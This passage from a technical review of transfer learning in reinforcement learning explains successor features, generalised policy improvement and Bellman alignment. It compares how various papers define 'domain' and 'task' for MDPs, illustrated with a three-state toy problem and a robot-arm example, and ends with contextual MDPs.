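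Fitted Q-iteration, a related method for stored data, changes the labels in explicit jumps. It fits a function to one set of labels, uses that function to compute new labels, and fits again. *Importance Weighted Transfer of Samples in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this as a sequence of supervised learning problems. Luo, Gan and Cong (2026) note in *Direct Knowledge Transfer for Offline Q-Learning* that an error in one round goes into the labels of the next.

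The learning method makes the label change during training, and the changes stop when the estimates settle. The label's dependence on later events is part of the decision problem, so it remains after training. An agent that has learned version 1 perfectly has a stable label of 3 for going right from A, but that label is wrong in version 2.

### Separating the reward from the rest

When only the reward changes, part of the Q-value can carry over. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

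r(s, a, s') = φ(s, a, s') · w

Here φ is a list of numbers that describes a step, w is a list of weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The assumption excludes nothing in principle, because the reward itself could be one of the features. Putting the sum into the definition of the Q-value gives

Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w, where ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … | start in s, take a, then follow π]

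The entries of ψ are the successor features. They give the discounted total of each feature that the agent will encounter if it takes action a and then follows π. They obey a Bellman equation with φ in place of the reward, so any method that learns Q-values can learn them.

In the three-state problem two features are enough. One is 1 when the agent acts in B, and the other is 1 when it picks y in C. The weights are (1, 3) in version 1, (1, 0.5) in version 2 and (1, −1) in version 3. For every policy, ψ(A, left) = (1, 0), and going left is worth 1. For going right, the result depends on the choice in C:

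| Choice in C | ψ(A, right) | Q-value in version 1 | Q-value in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | (0, 1) | 0 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 3 | 0 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| x | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| coin toss | (0, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.25 |

An agent that has learned ψ in version 1 needs only the new weights to evaluate its old policy in version 2. It learns them by predicting observed rewards from features, which is ordinary supervised learning.

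The successor features also contain the occupancy measure. If there is one feature for each possible step, ψ is the discounted number of times the agent will take each step, starting from a chosen state and action. This is the occupancy measure for that starting point, without the factor 1 − γ. The Q-value is therefore these counts multiplied by the rewards and summed. In supervised learning, P(X) can change while P(Y|X) stays the same, but in reinforcement learning a change of policy generally changes both the inputs the agent sees and their labels.

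The separation works for a fixed policy but not for Q∗. If w₂ is the reward for y, the optimal Q-value of going right is max(0, w₂), because the best policy switches to x when w₂ is negative. Changing the reward can change the optimal policy, and therefore the successor features.

### Generalised policy improvement

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues deal with this by combining old policies. The agent evaluates each stored policy under the new reward and then, in each state, takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

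π(s) = the action a with the highest value of maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s, a)

They call this generalised policy improvement. Its guarantee is

Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

where ε is the largest error in the estimated Q-values. With exact estimates, the new policy is at least as good as every stored policy, and it can be better than all of them if different policies are best in different states. The penalty for errors can be large. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the estimates permits a loss of 2. Successor features only make the evaluation cheap, and *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) notes that the guarantee does not require them.

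Suppose the agent has stored only the best policy for version 1, which goes right and picks y. In version 2, it computes a value of 1 for left and 0.5 for right, so it goes left. It has found the best policy with no practice in version 2 beyond learning the new payoff.

Going from version 3 to version 1 works less well. The stored policy goes left in A and picks x in C, so ψ(A, right) = (0, 0). Under version 1's weights, going right is valued at 0 and going left at 1, so the agent goes left and collects 1 when it could have had 3. It would pick y if it were ever in C, but the values at A are calculated as if it followed the old policy after the first step. Evaluating the improved policy and then improving it again would give the right answer, but that requires learning new successor features. The agent is still guaranteed to do no worse than its stored policy, but not to find the best policy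 for the new reward.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues also bound the distance from the best policy. The loss in Q-value is at most

(2/(1 − γ)) × (φₘₐₓ × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

where φₘₐₓ is the size of the largest feature vector and wⱼ are the weights of the problems already solved. The loss is small if the agent has solved a problem with similar weights. For large differences the bound has little content. With γ = 0.9 and no estimation error, it allows a loss of 20 × 4 = 80 between versions 3 and 1, in a problem where no return exceeds 3. A follow-up by Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2019), *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, works with the largest difference in reward at any state and action, which needs no features at all.

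Their 2016 experiments were more encouraging than the bound. In one, an agent crossed four rooms and picked up objects of three kinds on the way to a goal. The rewards for the objects changed every 20,000 steps, 250 times in all. An agent using successor features earned more than twice the average return of probabilistic policy reuse, an older transfer method, which earned about twice as much as Q-learning.

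In the other experiment, a simulated robotic arm had to reach 12 locations but trained on only four. As it learned to reach one location, its performance improved on all the others, including the eight it never trained on. The test was generous because the features were the distances to all 12 locations, so during training the arm was already learning to predict how far it would be from the eight test locations.

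Both experiments kept the dynamics fixed. If going right from A began to lead to B half of the time, ψ(A, right) would change from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5) for an agent that picks y, and the stored value would be wrong.

In the opposite case, the reward stays fixed and the dynamics change. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a reward from expert demonstrations in one environment, such as driving on a test track, and then compute Q-values for another, such as city streets. Many rewards lead to the same expert behaviour, so the method needs a convention for choosing one. Errors in the inferred reward then carry over into the new Q-values. Hao and colleagues reduce this effect by solving the equations for both environments together, and they tested the method in a sepsis treatment simulator.

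### Why reused Bellman targets are biased

Often both the reward and the dynamics differ. Let V(s) be the highest Q∗-value available in state s. Luo, Gan and Cong split the difference between the optimal Q-values of a source and a target problem into three parts:

Q∗_source(s, a) − Q∗_target(s, a) =
R_source(s, a) − R_target(s, a)
+ γ Σ [P_source(s'|s, a) − P_target(s'|s, a)] V_source(s')
+ γ Σ P_target(s'|s, a) [V_source(s') − V_target(s')]

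The lines after the equals sign give the difference in immediate reward, the effect of different dynamics and the difference in future value. With version 1 as the source and version 2 as the target, the difference for y in C is 2.5 and comes entirely from the reward. The difference for going right from A is also 2.5, but all of it comes from future value. Chai, Chen and Fan observe that researchers can check assumptions about rewards, which the agent sees directly, but differences in future value are hard to verify or learn.

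Mixing Bellman targets from the two problems is therefore risky. A trip from A to C with a reward of 0 is equally possible in versions 1 and 2, but its settled Bellman target from version 1 is 3, while the correct label in version 2 is 0.5. With ten source trips for every target trip, the average label is (10 × 3 + 0.5)/11 = 2.77, so the agent goes right when it should go left. The average falls below 1, the value of going left, only when target trips outnumber source trips by more than four to one. Collecting more data does not shrink the error if the proportion of source trips stays the same.

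### One-step Bellman alignment

Chai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Transfer under Task Shift via Bellman Alignment*, remove this bias with a method that Chai, Chen and Fan had introduced for stored data, called re-weighted targeting. The derivation starts from the average Bellman target in the source:

R_source(s, a) + γ Σ P_source(s'|s, a) V_source(s')

The future value belongs to the wrong problem, so the method replaces it with the target's value:

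R_source(s, a) + γ Σ P_source(s'|s, a) V_target(s')

The next states still occur with the source's frequencies. The method therefore weights each by the ratio ω(s'|s, a) = P_target(s'|s, a) / P_source(s'|s, a):

R_source(s, a) + γ Σ P_source(s'|s, a) ω(s'|s, a) V_target(s')
= R_source(s, a) + γ Σ P_target(s'|s, a) V_target(s')

The source probabilities cancel. The correct label for the target problem is R_target(s, a) + γ Σ P_target(s'|s, a) V_target(s'), so

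correct label − aligned label = R_target(s, a) − R_source(s, a)

Only the difference in immediate reward is left, and it doesn't depend on the policy or later events. The cancellation works for any V, as long as both labels use the same one, so the agent can use its current estimate of V_target. The labels change as the estimate improves, but the difference between them stays fixed.

The weights work like those for indoor and outdoor photographs, but they apply to the outcomes of an action instead of the inputs. Unlike ratios of occupancy measures, they do not depend on the policy, because the dynamics do not depend on it. They still cannot make up for states and actions missing from the source data.

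A variant of the three-state problem illustrates both corrections. Suppose that in the source, going right from A leads to C or B with probability 0.5 each. In the target, it leads to C with probability 0.8 and to B with probability 0.2. The source has the payoffs of version 1 and the target has those of version 2, so the target's values are 0.5 for C and 1 for B.

| Label for going right from A | Calculation | Result |
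|---|---|---|
| Source's own Bellman target | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 | 2 |
| With the target's values | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 | 0.75 |
| With the target's values and weights of 1.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 | 0.6 |
| Correct label | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 | 0.6 |

The aligned label is exact because the immediate reward in A is the same in both problems. For y in C, the aligned label is 3 and the correct label is 0.5, so the agent still has to learn a difference of −2.5 from target data.

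The learning method works backwards from the last step of the episode. At each step it fits a baseline to the aligned source labels, then fits a correction to the baseline's errors on target data. The sum of the two is the new estimate. Chai, Zhang and colleagues add a bonus for uncertain actions so that the agent tries them. Chai, Chen and Fan note that, because the method works backwards, source data that improve the value estimates at one step also improve the labels at the step before.

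### Conditions and guarantees

The derivation requires the two problems to have the same states and actions. It also requires overlapping dynamics, meaning that if an action can lead to a state in the target, it can also lead there in the source. If going right in the source always led to C, no source trip would include a move to B. The weight for C would then be 0.8, and the aligned label would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 instead of 0.6.

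The programmer must also know or estimate the ratio of the dynamics, and errors in the estimate directly affect the labels. If the difference in dynamics is itself simple, the method can avoid this by setting all weights to 1 and letting the correction absorb the difference. The theory also assumes that source data cover the states and actions well, and that the reward difference is simpler than the target's Q-function, for instance smoother or dependent on fewer dimensions.

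Chai, Zhang and colleagues bound the agent's regret, the total return it loses over all its episodes compared with the best policy. The bound has two terms. The first depends on the complexity of the reward difference, not of the whole target problem. The second comes from limited source data and errors in the estimated ratio, and it shrinks as the amount of source data per target episode grows. With plentiful source data, the agent therefore needs to explore only enough to learn the difference between the problems.

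"Plentiful" is a demanding condition here because the source term still reflects the complexity of the full problem. If the amount of source data per target episode stays constant, that term can grow faster than the other. The earlier bound by Chai, Chen and Fan, for stored data, contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the number of steps left in the episode, and they leave removing it as an open problem.

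### Experiments

Chai, Zhang and colleagues tested alignment on a four-dimensional grid with nine positions in each dimension (6,561 states). Episodes lasted eight steps. They drew the target's reward for each state and action from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and made the source's reward by adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 to it. The source data came from 1,024 episodes of random exploration. A learner with a table of Q-values then trained for 300 episodes, and one with a neural network (a single hidden layer of 128 units) trained for 5,000.

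In both cases the aligned method learned faster than Q-learning on target data alone. Simply pooling source and target data often did worse than ignoring the source, as the bias calculation predicts.

The experiment supports the diagnosis better than it supports the full theory. Only the rewards differed, so the experiment did not test the weights for different dynamics. With noise three times as large as the signal, the correlation between source and target rewards is only about 0.32. The regret bound relies on the reward difference having a simple pattern, but here it has none because the noise is independent for every state and action. The theory therefore does not explain why the source helped as much as it did.

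Chai, Chen and Fan ran a more realistic test using records of 20,943 intensive-care admissions from a Boston hospital. They fitted separate neural-network simulators of sepsis treatment to female patients (the source) and male patients (the target). The agent chose among nine combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, over five time steps. It had 10,000 simulated source patients and between 100 and 500 simulated target patients.

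The policies that used source data earned substantially more reward than those that did not. Their results with 100 and 500 target patients differed only in the third decimal place. That could mean that alignment worked very well, or that the two simulators were so similar that little needed correcting. A comparison with simple pooling would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the only baseline was trained on target data alone.

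Luo, Gan and Cong's method keeps each problem's own Bellman targets. In every round of fitted Q-iteration, it estimates all the Q-functions together, with a penalty that pulls the target problem's coefficients towards a weighted average of the source problems' coefficients. The method therefore doesn't need to estimate the ratio between the dynamics, but it must assume that the whole difference between Q-functions, including future values, is simple. Alignment assumes only that the difference in immediate reward is simple, but it needs dynamics that overlap and a good estimate of their ratio.

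## How have researchers redefined domain and task?

An MDP has no fixed input distribution and no labels for individual inputs, so researchers studying transfer in reinforcement learning have to redefine "domain" and "task". Some use one or both words for the whole MDP. Others divide its components between the two words but disagree about which components belong to each.

### One word for the whole MDP

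Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, use "task" and "MDP" interchangeably. They sort transfer methods by the differences between source and target that each method can handle, so they needed a list of possible differences more than a boundary between domain and task. They illustrate the list with the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. The problem becomes a new task if the engine is stronger, the hill is more slippery, the car has no neutral gear, the starting point or goal changes, the reward depends on the distance to the goal, or the state description gives only the car's velocity.

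Taylor and Stone, in *An Introduction to Inter-task Transfer for Reinforcement Learning*, use "domain" more loosely, to mean "a setting for multiple related tasks". One of their examples is Keepaway, in which a team of simulated footballers tries to keep the ball from its opponents. With three keepers against two takers, the player with the ball chooses among three actions using 13 state variables. With four against three, there are four actions and 19 variables. Taylor and Stone treat these as two tasks in one domain. The definition suits researchers choosing test problems, but it doesn't include a rule for deciding when two tasks are related.

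In *A Framework for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Konidaris proposes that tasks are related if some set of features exists in all of them and keeps the same meaning. For a robot that searches buildings for sources of heat, a temperature reading means the same thing in every building, but a position on its map does not. Konidaris calls the shared features an agent-space and the full description of a task its problem-space. The agent solves each task in its problem-space and transfers what it has learned through the agent-space.

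Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use "MDP", "domain" and "task" interchangeably. For example, two domains for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, can differ in the positions the runner can reach, the forces its joints can apply, the reward, the physics or the starting states. Zhu, Lin and colleagues define transfer learning as learning the best policy for a target domain from information about both the source domains and the target. They allow the source and target to be the same MDP, as when one agent passes its knowledge to another, whereas Taylor and Stone say that learning with an identical source and target is technically not transfer.

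Sabatelli adapts the definition of Zhu and colleagues and makes explicit that the MDP replaces the supervised domain, and that learning the best policy for that MDP replaces the predictive function. Sabatelli calls the result "arguably less general" than the supervised definition, because a supervised domain can take many forms while this one must be an MDP. The definition also lists the transferred knowledge separately, since reinforcement learning has more kinds of knowledge to transfer, such as policies, rewards and recorded experience. But no component of the MDP belongs to the task alone, so the definition cannot express that two problems share a domain but differ in task.

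### Dividing the MDP

Lazaric (2012), in *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, also calls the whole MDP a task, but gives names to its parts:

task M = ⟨S, A, T, R⟩

domain of the task = S × A

objective of the task = T and R

A reinforcement learning problem has a set of states S, a set of actions A, dynamics T and a reward function R. Lazaric treats the states and actions as the domain, and sorts transfer problems by whether the source and target share them. An agent can at least try out its old solution if the domain is the same, but if it differs, someone must first work out which old states and actions correspond to which new ones. For example, a table of Q-values from three-against-two Keepaway has no column for the fourth action in four-against-three.

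*Transfer Learning in Robotics* extends the supervised pair of domain and task to three parts, {R, D, T}. R is the robot, including its body, its way of moving and its sensors. D is the domain, which the review equates with the environment, the physical or simulated world around the robot. T is the task, a goal the robot can achieve by acting in that environment. Roboticists often want to transfer a skill between different machines, or from a human demonstrator to a machine, and a two-part definition has no obvious place for the body. With three parts, the source and target can differ in the robot, the domain, the task or any combination of these.

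Balloch and colleagues follow the supervised definitions slot by slot:

D = {S, P(s', r|s, a)}

T = {A, Q(s, a)}

Balloch and colleagues replace the input space with states and the output space with actions. They replace P(X) with the joint probability of the next state and reward, and P(Y|X) with the Q-value. They introduce these definitions because an agent's data depend on its policy and exploration method, neither of which appears in D. Their replacement for P(X) describes how the environment responds to an action, but not how often the agent meets each state.

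A related paper, *Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024), keeps this domain but calls the task "a function of the approach", with {A, Q} as the example for methods like Q-learning. Balloch's thesis then rearranges the components:

D = {S, A, P}

T = {R, Π∗(S, A)}

Π∗ is the set of optimal solutions to the MDP. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers kept states and dynamics in the definition of the domain, added actions, and removed the reward.

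### Five changes to one robot

Suppose a robot arm pushes a block across a workbench. The state consists of a camera picture, taken when the block has come to rest, and the angles of the arm's joints. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step that begins with the block on a certain spot, which has no visible mark. Now consider five changes, one at a time:

- Someone repaints the bench, so the pictures have new colours.
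- Someone polishes the bench, so the block slides further.
- The goal moves to a different spot.
- The arm gets an extra joint.
- The programmer raises the exploration rate ε from 0.1 to 0.3.

Repainting pairs each old picture with a new one. In the comparison below, two policies or sets of Q-values count as equal if they agree on paired states. Each entry lists the part of the definition that changes.

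| Definition | New colours | Less friction | Moved goal | Extra joint | More exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and Stone | task | task | task | task | neither |
| Lazaric | domain | objective | objective | domain and objective | neither |
| Zhu and colleagues | both (one concept) | both | both | both | neither |
| Sabatelli | domain | domain | domain | domain | neither |
| *Transfer Learning in Robotics* | domain, or robot if the camera is new | domain | task, or another instance of the same task | robot | neither |
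| Balloch and colleagues | domain | usually both | both | both | depends on the meaning of Q |
| Balloch (thesis) | domain | domain, and task if the best policy changes | task | both | neither by the formula, arguably task by the text |

The definitions differ even on the moved goal, which most people would call a new task in the same domain. Balloch's thesis also classifies it this way. Under Sabatelli's definition, the robot has entered a new domain. Under the 2022 definition by Balloch and colleagues, both the domain and the task change, because the domain includes the reward. *Transfer Learning in Robotics* leaves a similar case open, saying that if a robot can throw at one target, throwing at another is at least a new instance of the same task and possibly a new task.

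The two definitions contradict each other when friction is lowered. Lazaric counts the dynamics as part of the task's objective, so polishing the bench creates a different task in the same domain, even though the robot is still trying to get the block to the same spot. The robotics definition counts friction as part of the environment, and therefore the domain, so the polished bench is a different domain.

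Authors also differ on the extra joint. For Lazaric, it changes the domain because it changes the states and actions. Taylor and Stone would call it a new task in the same domain, by analogy with Keepaway, where extra players also bring extra actions. *Transfer Learning in Robotics* classifies the joint as part of the robot, while Balloch's thesis classifies the robot's body and sensors as part of the environment, along with everything else outside the agent's decision-making.

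### The missing exploration rate

A higher exploration rate is not a change of domain under any of the seven definitions. But in the three-state problem, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the share of steps that an agent preferring left spends in C from 2.5% to 7.5%. In supervised learning, this change in P(X) would be a change of domain.

Under the 2022 definition by Balloch and colleagues, the change can count as a change in the task, though not in the domain, and only if Q means the value of the agent's own behaviour. SARSA estimates that value, and in version 1 of the three-state problem its estimate for going right falls from about 2.85 to about 2.55, so the labels change and therefore the task does too. Q-learning's estimate settles at 3 either way. Balloch and colleagues name Q-learning as their example, so the natural reading of their definition is that nothing changes.

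Petangoda, Deisenroth and Monk (2021), in *Learning to Transfer*, give a more general definition that includes the policy. They describe any learning problem by a process that generates data and a structure that the process uses. In reinforcement learning, the process samples a run through the MDP given the dynamics, the reward function and the policy. The learning task is the part of the structure to be learned. Raising ε in an ε-greedy policy therefore changes the data-generating process, but not necessarily the task.

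It makes sense to leave exploration out of the definition of a domain. Taylor and Stone describe it as part of the learning method, and researchers usually want the source and target fixed before the agent starts. If the exploration rate were part of the domain, an agent that explores less as it trains would enter a new domain in every episode. The drawback of leaving it out is that two sets of recorded experience from one MDP count as coming from the same domain even if one of them never includes state C, so anyone judging whether the data will be useful has to describe the behaviour policy separately.

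### Tasks that depend on the learning algorithm

If a task includes Q, its definition depends on which Q is meant. If Q is the network's current estimate, the task changes with every update. If Q is the value of the current policy, the task changes whenever the policy does, and two agents that learn the same MDP by SARSA and by Q-learning have different tasks. Some algorithms do not estimate Q-values at all. *Is Exploration All You Need?* gives {A, Q} as an example of a task, but this does not fit its agents well, because they all use PPO, which adjusts the policy directly.

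One reply is that the algorithm matters for transfer because an agent can pass on only what it has learned. Stored Q-values, for example, are of little use to a learner that doesn't represent Q-values. Taylor and Stone make the same observation, but they list the permitted learning algorithms separately from the permitted differences between tasks, so a researcher can still say that two algorithms attempted the same task. *Is Exploration All You Need?* also needs this separation, since it compares eleven exploration methods on the same five transfer problems.

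Another reply is to use only optimal quantities, such as Q∗ or Balloch's Π∗. These do not depend on how the agent behaves while it learns, but they do depend on the discount factor γ, which Balloch leaves out of the MDP. Tuning γ can therefore change the optimal policy without changing Balloch's MDP. This gives a narrow justification for Balloch's statement that the task depends on both the MDP and the approach to solving it. Zhu and colleagues and Sabatelli include γ in the MDP, which removes this dependence.

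### Dynamics that change the task

Including the optimal solutions in the task causes a different problem, because those solutions depend on the dynamics. In version 1, going left from A is worth 1, and going right leads to C and a payoff of 3. If going right instead reaches C only with probability p, and otherwise ends the episode with no reward, it is worth 3p.

With p = 0.8, going right is worth 2.4 and is still the best action. The dynamics have changed but the reward function and the best policy have not, so in Balloch's terms only the domain is new. With p = 0.2, going right is worth 0.6, so the best action is left, and both the domain and the task are new. The best action switches at p = 1/3, so a tiny change in p around that value can decide whether the task has changed. In version 2, where y gives a reward of only 0.5, going right is never worth more than 0.5, so no value of p changes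 the best action in A. The same change in the dynamics can therefore change the task in one problem but not in another.

Balloch regards this as an advantage. Balloch uses the term "nuisance novelties", from a theory of novelty by Terrance Boult and colleagues, for changes that leave the optimal solution the same. Under the thesis's definitions, these changes alter the domain but not the task. The category is useful because an agent that reacts to every change in its environment may discard a policy that still works. Balloch also argues that the thesis's definition covers more than Boult's, since it can describe a change in the reward or the solution method without a change in the domain.

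The thesis also uses optimal solutions in a second classification. A "barrier" makes the best solution longer, as when a door that needed one key now needs two. A "shortcut" makes it shorter, as when the door no longer needs a key. A "delta" leaves the length the same, as when the door needs a key of a different colour. In each case the agent still has to reach the goal, and Balloch assumes that its "mission" stays constant. Balloch also writes that the thesis studies only changes to both domain and task. These statements are consistent if the task changes through its optimal solutions while the mission stays the same, but the thesis uses the letter T for both.

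The classification is easier for a researcher to use than for the agent. Someone who designs a test problem can solve it before and after the change and compare the solutions. An agent that has just met the change does not know the new optimal policy, and transfer is meant to help find it. The word "nuisance" describes a novelty's effect on the best possible agent, and the effect on a trained agent can be much larger. Repainting the workbench leaves the best push for every position of the block unchanged, but a neural network that has seen only a grey bench may push badly on a blue one.

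The pair {R, Π∗} is also partly redundant, because the states, actions, dynamics, reward, discount factor and starting distribution already determine the optimal solutions Π∗. Including Π∗ also ties the task to the domain. The supervised definitions do not have this problem. A change in the world often affects both P(X) and P(Y|X), as in the example of blond hair in Italy and Norway, but any P(X) can in principle go with any P(Y|X) on the same input space. Dropping Π∗ would leave the simpler division D = {S, A, P} and T = {R}, but researchers could no longer use it to express the idea of a nuisance and would have to report separately whether the best policy had changed.

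### One scoring rule, two reward functions

Even the simpler division fails if the reward depends on the outcome of an action. Suppose the robot now receives 1 whenever a push ends with the block on the goal spot. Let g(s') be this scoring rule, equal to 1 if the block is on the spot in state s' and 0 otherwise. The expected reward for a push is

R(s, a) = Σ P(s'|s, a) · g(s')

From one position, a particular push puts the block on the spot 80% of the time. On the polished bench, the same push usually sends the block too far and succeeds only 30% of the time, so R(s, a) falls from 0.8 to 0.3, although nobody has moved the goal or changed the rule. Under Balloch's formula, the task has changed, even if that push is still the best available.

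In *RIFT*, Won, Roozbehani and Dahleh (2026) define a source and target that share states, actions, discount factor, starting distribution and "task objective", but may differ in dynamics and expected rewards. They note that a shared rule for scoring transitions can give different rewards for the same state and action once the dynamics change.

The remedy is to include the scoring rule in the task but not the expected reward. Whether a definition already does this depends on its notation for the reward function. Taylor and Stone write the reward as a function of the state that the agent reaches, R(s), and Zhu and colleagues write it as R(s, a, s'). Polishing the bench changes neither of these functions, but it does change Balloch's R(s, a).

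A scoring rule can stay the same even when the state space changes. Konidaris calls tasks "reward-linked" if they all give reward for the same kinds of interaction, such as a fixed amount for finding food. The rule takes a description of the environment as well as the state, so it can apply in buildings with entirely different maps. For the workbench, such a rule would be "1 if the block is on the spot", regardless of what the camera sees or how many joints the arm has.

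The expected reward still matters to the learner because it appears in the Bellman equation. The one-step alignment described earlier corrects the source's future values, but the correct label for this push differs from the aligned label by 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. The agent has to learn that difference from target data even though both problems have the same rule. If the programmer knows the rule and the ratio of the dynamics, weighting the observed rewards by that ratio removes the difference.

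### Tasks that no reward function expresses

The definitions that describe a task by a reward function share the assumption that a reward function can express whatever the designer wants. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption for Markov reward functions, which depend only on the current step and not on the agent's earlier history. They considered three ways to state a task without mentioning reward: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, or an ordering of trajectories (the sequences of states and actions an agent can go through). For each, they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

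A small example shows why. An agent walks through two rooms in a fixed order and picks x or y in each. The task is to pick different actions in the two rooms, and either order will do. The state tells the agent only which room it is in. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards in the two rooms, the four possible policies have these returns:

| First room | Second room | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
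| x | y | r₁(x) + γr₂(y) | yes |
| y | x | r₁(y) + γr₂(x) | yes |
| x | x | r₁(x) + γr₂(x) | no |
| y | y | r₁(y) + γr₂(y) | no |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to r₁(x) + r₁(y) + γr₂(x) + γr₂(y), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would be larger than the second. The sums are equal, so no choice of rewards makes exactly the acceptable policies best.

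The designer can solve this by adding a memory of the agent's first choice to the state, then giving a reward of 1 if the agent chooses differently in the second room. But this changes the set of states, which Lazaric and Balloch both place in the domain. Some tasks can therefore be stated as a reward only after the domain is changed, so a researcher cannot always hold the domain fixed and choose the task freely.

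*Transfer Learning in Robotics* avoids this difficulty by defining a task as a goal, but that definition is less precise. The limitation has little effect on most published experiments, because they start from a reward function and their tasks can therefore be expressed as one. It matters more when someone starts from a description of the behaviour they want. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Abel, Dabney and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists.

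### Usage in 2026

Recent papers have not settled on one meaning of "domain". In *RIFT*, "cross-domain" transfer means that source and target differ in gravity, friction or the shape of the robot's body while the objective stays the same. Won and colleagues place their work in a literature on changes in body, observations, actions or dynamics, which covers nearly everything in an MDP except the goal. This range is close to Balloch's definition of domain, {S, A, P}, and much wider than Lazaric's, under which halving the friction does not change the domain.

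*RIFT* relies on a meaning of "domain" in which the source and target share an objective. It has about a million recorded steps from the source and only 5,000 from the target. It pairs low-reward source steps with high-reward ones, learns how the two kinds differ, and applies that difference to low-reward target steps to create artificial training data. This makes sense only if improvement means roughly the same thing in both problems. In 24 tests with changed gravity or body shape, *RIFT* had the highest average score in 16, and its total score was 26% above the strongest competing method's. Its gains were less consistent on Walker2d and Ant, two of the four simulated robots. The tests do not include a source with a different goal, which would be a different problem.

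Even within *RIFT*, "task" has two uses. The source and target share a "task objective", but the paper also calls its four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant) tasks. Each robot has its own states and actions as well as a goal, so the second use is closer to Taylor and Stone's.

The paper on one-step Bellman alignment by Chai, Zhang and colleagues, also from 2026, has "Task Shift" in its title, and its method allows both the reward and the dynamics to differ. If a robot's floor becomes more slippery, that change is therefore a domain shift in one 2026 paper's usage and a task shift in the other's. Two papers are too few to show which usage is more common, but they do show that readers cannot tell from the words alone which components of the MDP have changed.

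## Can a distribution over environments restore the supervised definitions?

Although an agent's states have no fixed distribution, environments can have one. If each example is a whole environment, such as one level of a video game, a programmer can draw some levels for training and others for testing before the agent acts, then compare its scores on the two sets. This restores much of the supervised vocabulary, but the policy that is best on the training levels may do poorly on levels the agent has never seen.

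### Environments as examples

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, modelled a website that deals with many customers. A customer's behaviour depends on characteristics such as age, location and device, which stay the same throughout a visit but which the website does not observe. Hallak and colleagues call these characteristics the context. Each context has its own dynamics and rewards, so each is a separate decision problem.

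Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a broader definition:

contextual MDP = (Z, A, O, R, P, C, φ, ρ(z|c), p(c))

- C is the set of contexts, and p(c) is the probability of each.
- Z is the set of underlying states, and ρ(z|c) is the distribution of starting states in context c.
- A is the set of actions, which is the same in every context.
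- P and R are the dynamics and the reward function. Both can depend on the context.
- φ turns the state and the context into what the agent observes, and O is the set of possible observations.

The full state is the pair (z, c), and c never changes within an episode. In a game that generates its own levels, c is the random seed from which the program builds a level. The score of a policy π is its average return over contexts, and the generalisation gap is the difference between two such averages:

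J(π) = Σ p(c) · J(π, c)

gap = J_train(π) − J_test(π)

J(π, c) is the expected return in context c. It corresponds to the error e(x) in the photograph example, and p(c) corresponds to P(X). Reweighting therefore works again. Each context has weight p_test(c)/p_train(c), which does not change as the policy improves.

This works because the context is part of the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. The occupancy measure still depends on the policy, but that dependence is now within each example.

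The three versions of the three-state problem can serve as contexts. Suppose the agent cannot see which version it is in and all three are equally likely. Going right and picking y earns (3 + 0.5 − 1)/3 = 0.83 on average, so the agent should go left and take 1. If version 1 instead comes up half the time and the others a quarter each, going right and picking y earns 1.375 on average, so the agent should go right. The best action in A changes even though only p(c) has changed. If the agent can see the version number, the best policy is the same under both distributions. A shift in p(c) therefore resembles covariate shift only when the agent can tell the contexts apart.

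### Which shifts a context can describe

Kirk and colleagues study zero-shot generalisation, in which the agent gets no practice in the test environments. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names this restriction as the difference from transfer learning, which usually allows several episodes in the new environment. A policy with memory can still adapt within its single test episode.

The five changes to the workbench robot show how much the definition covers.

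| Change | What differs between contexts |
|---|---|
| New colours | Observation function φ |
| Less friction | Dynamics P |
| Moved goal | Reward R |
| Extra joint | Not covered, because the actions are fixed |
| More exploration | Nothing, because exploration belongs to the policy |

Three of the five become a change of context, so nobody has to assign them to the domain or the task. A designer could also include the extra joint by giving both arms the larger set of actions and making the additional ones do nothing on the simpler arm. But the definition is so general that it doesn't require contexts to have anything in common. Kirk and colleagues think it almost certainly impossible to prove guarantees from the definition alone, since it is easy to construct contexts where training gives no information about the test.

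Test contexts can come from the training distribution or from a different one. Suppose the robot trains with light blocks on slippery benches and heavy blocks on rough ones. A heavy block on a slippery bench is a new combination of familiar values, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation. A block heavier than any in training requires extrapolation. An experimenter can test these cases separately only by controlling weight and friction directly. Seeds don't allow this because they have no meaningful order and each one sets many features at once, so the experimenter can control only how many to train on.

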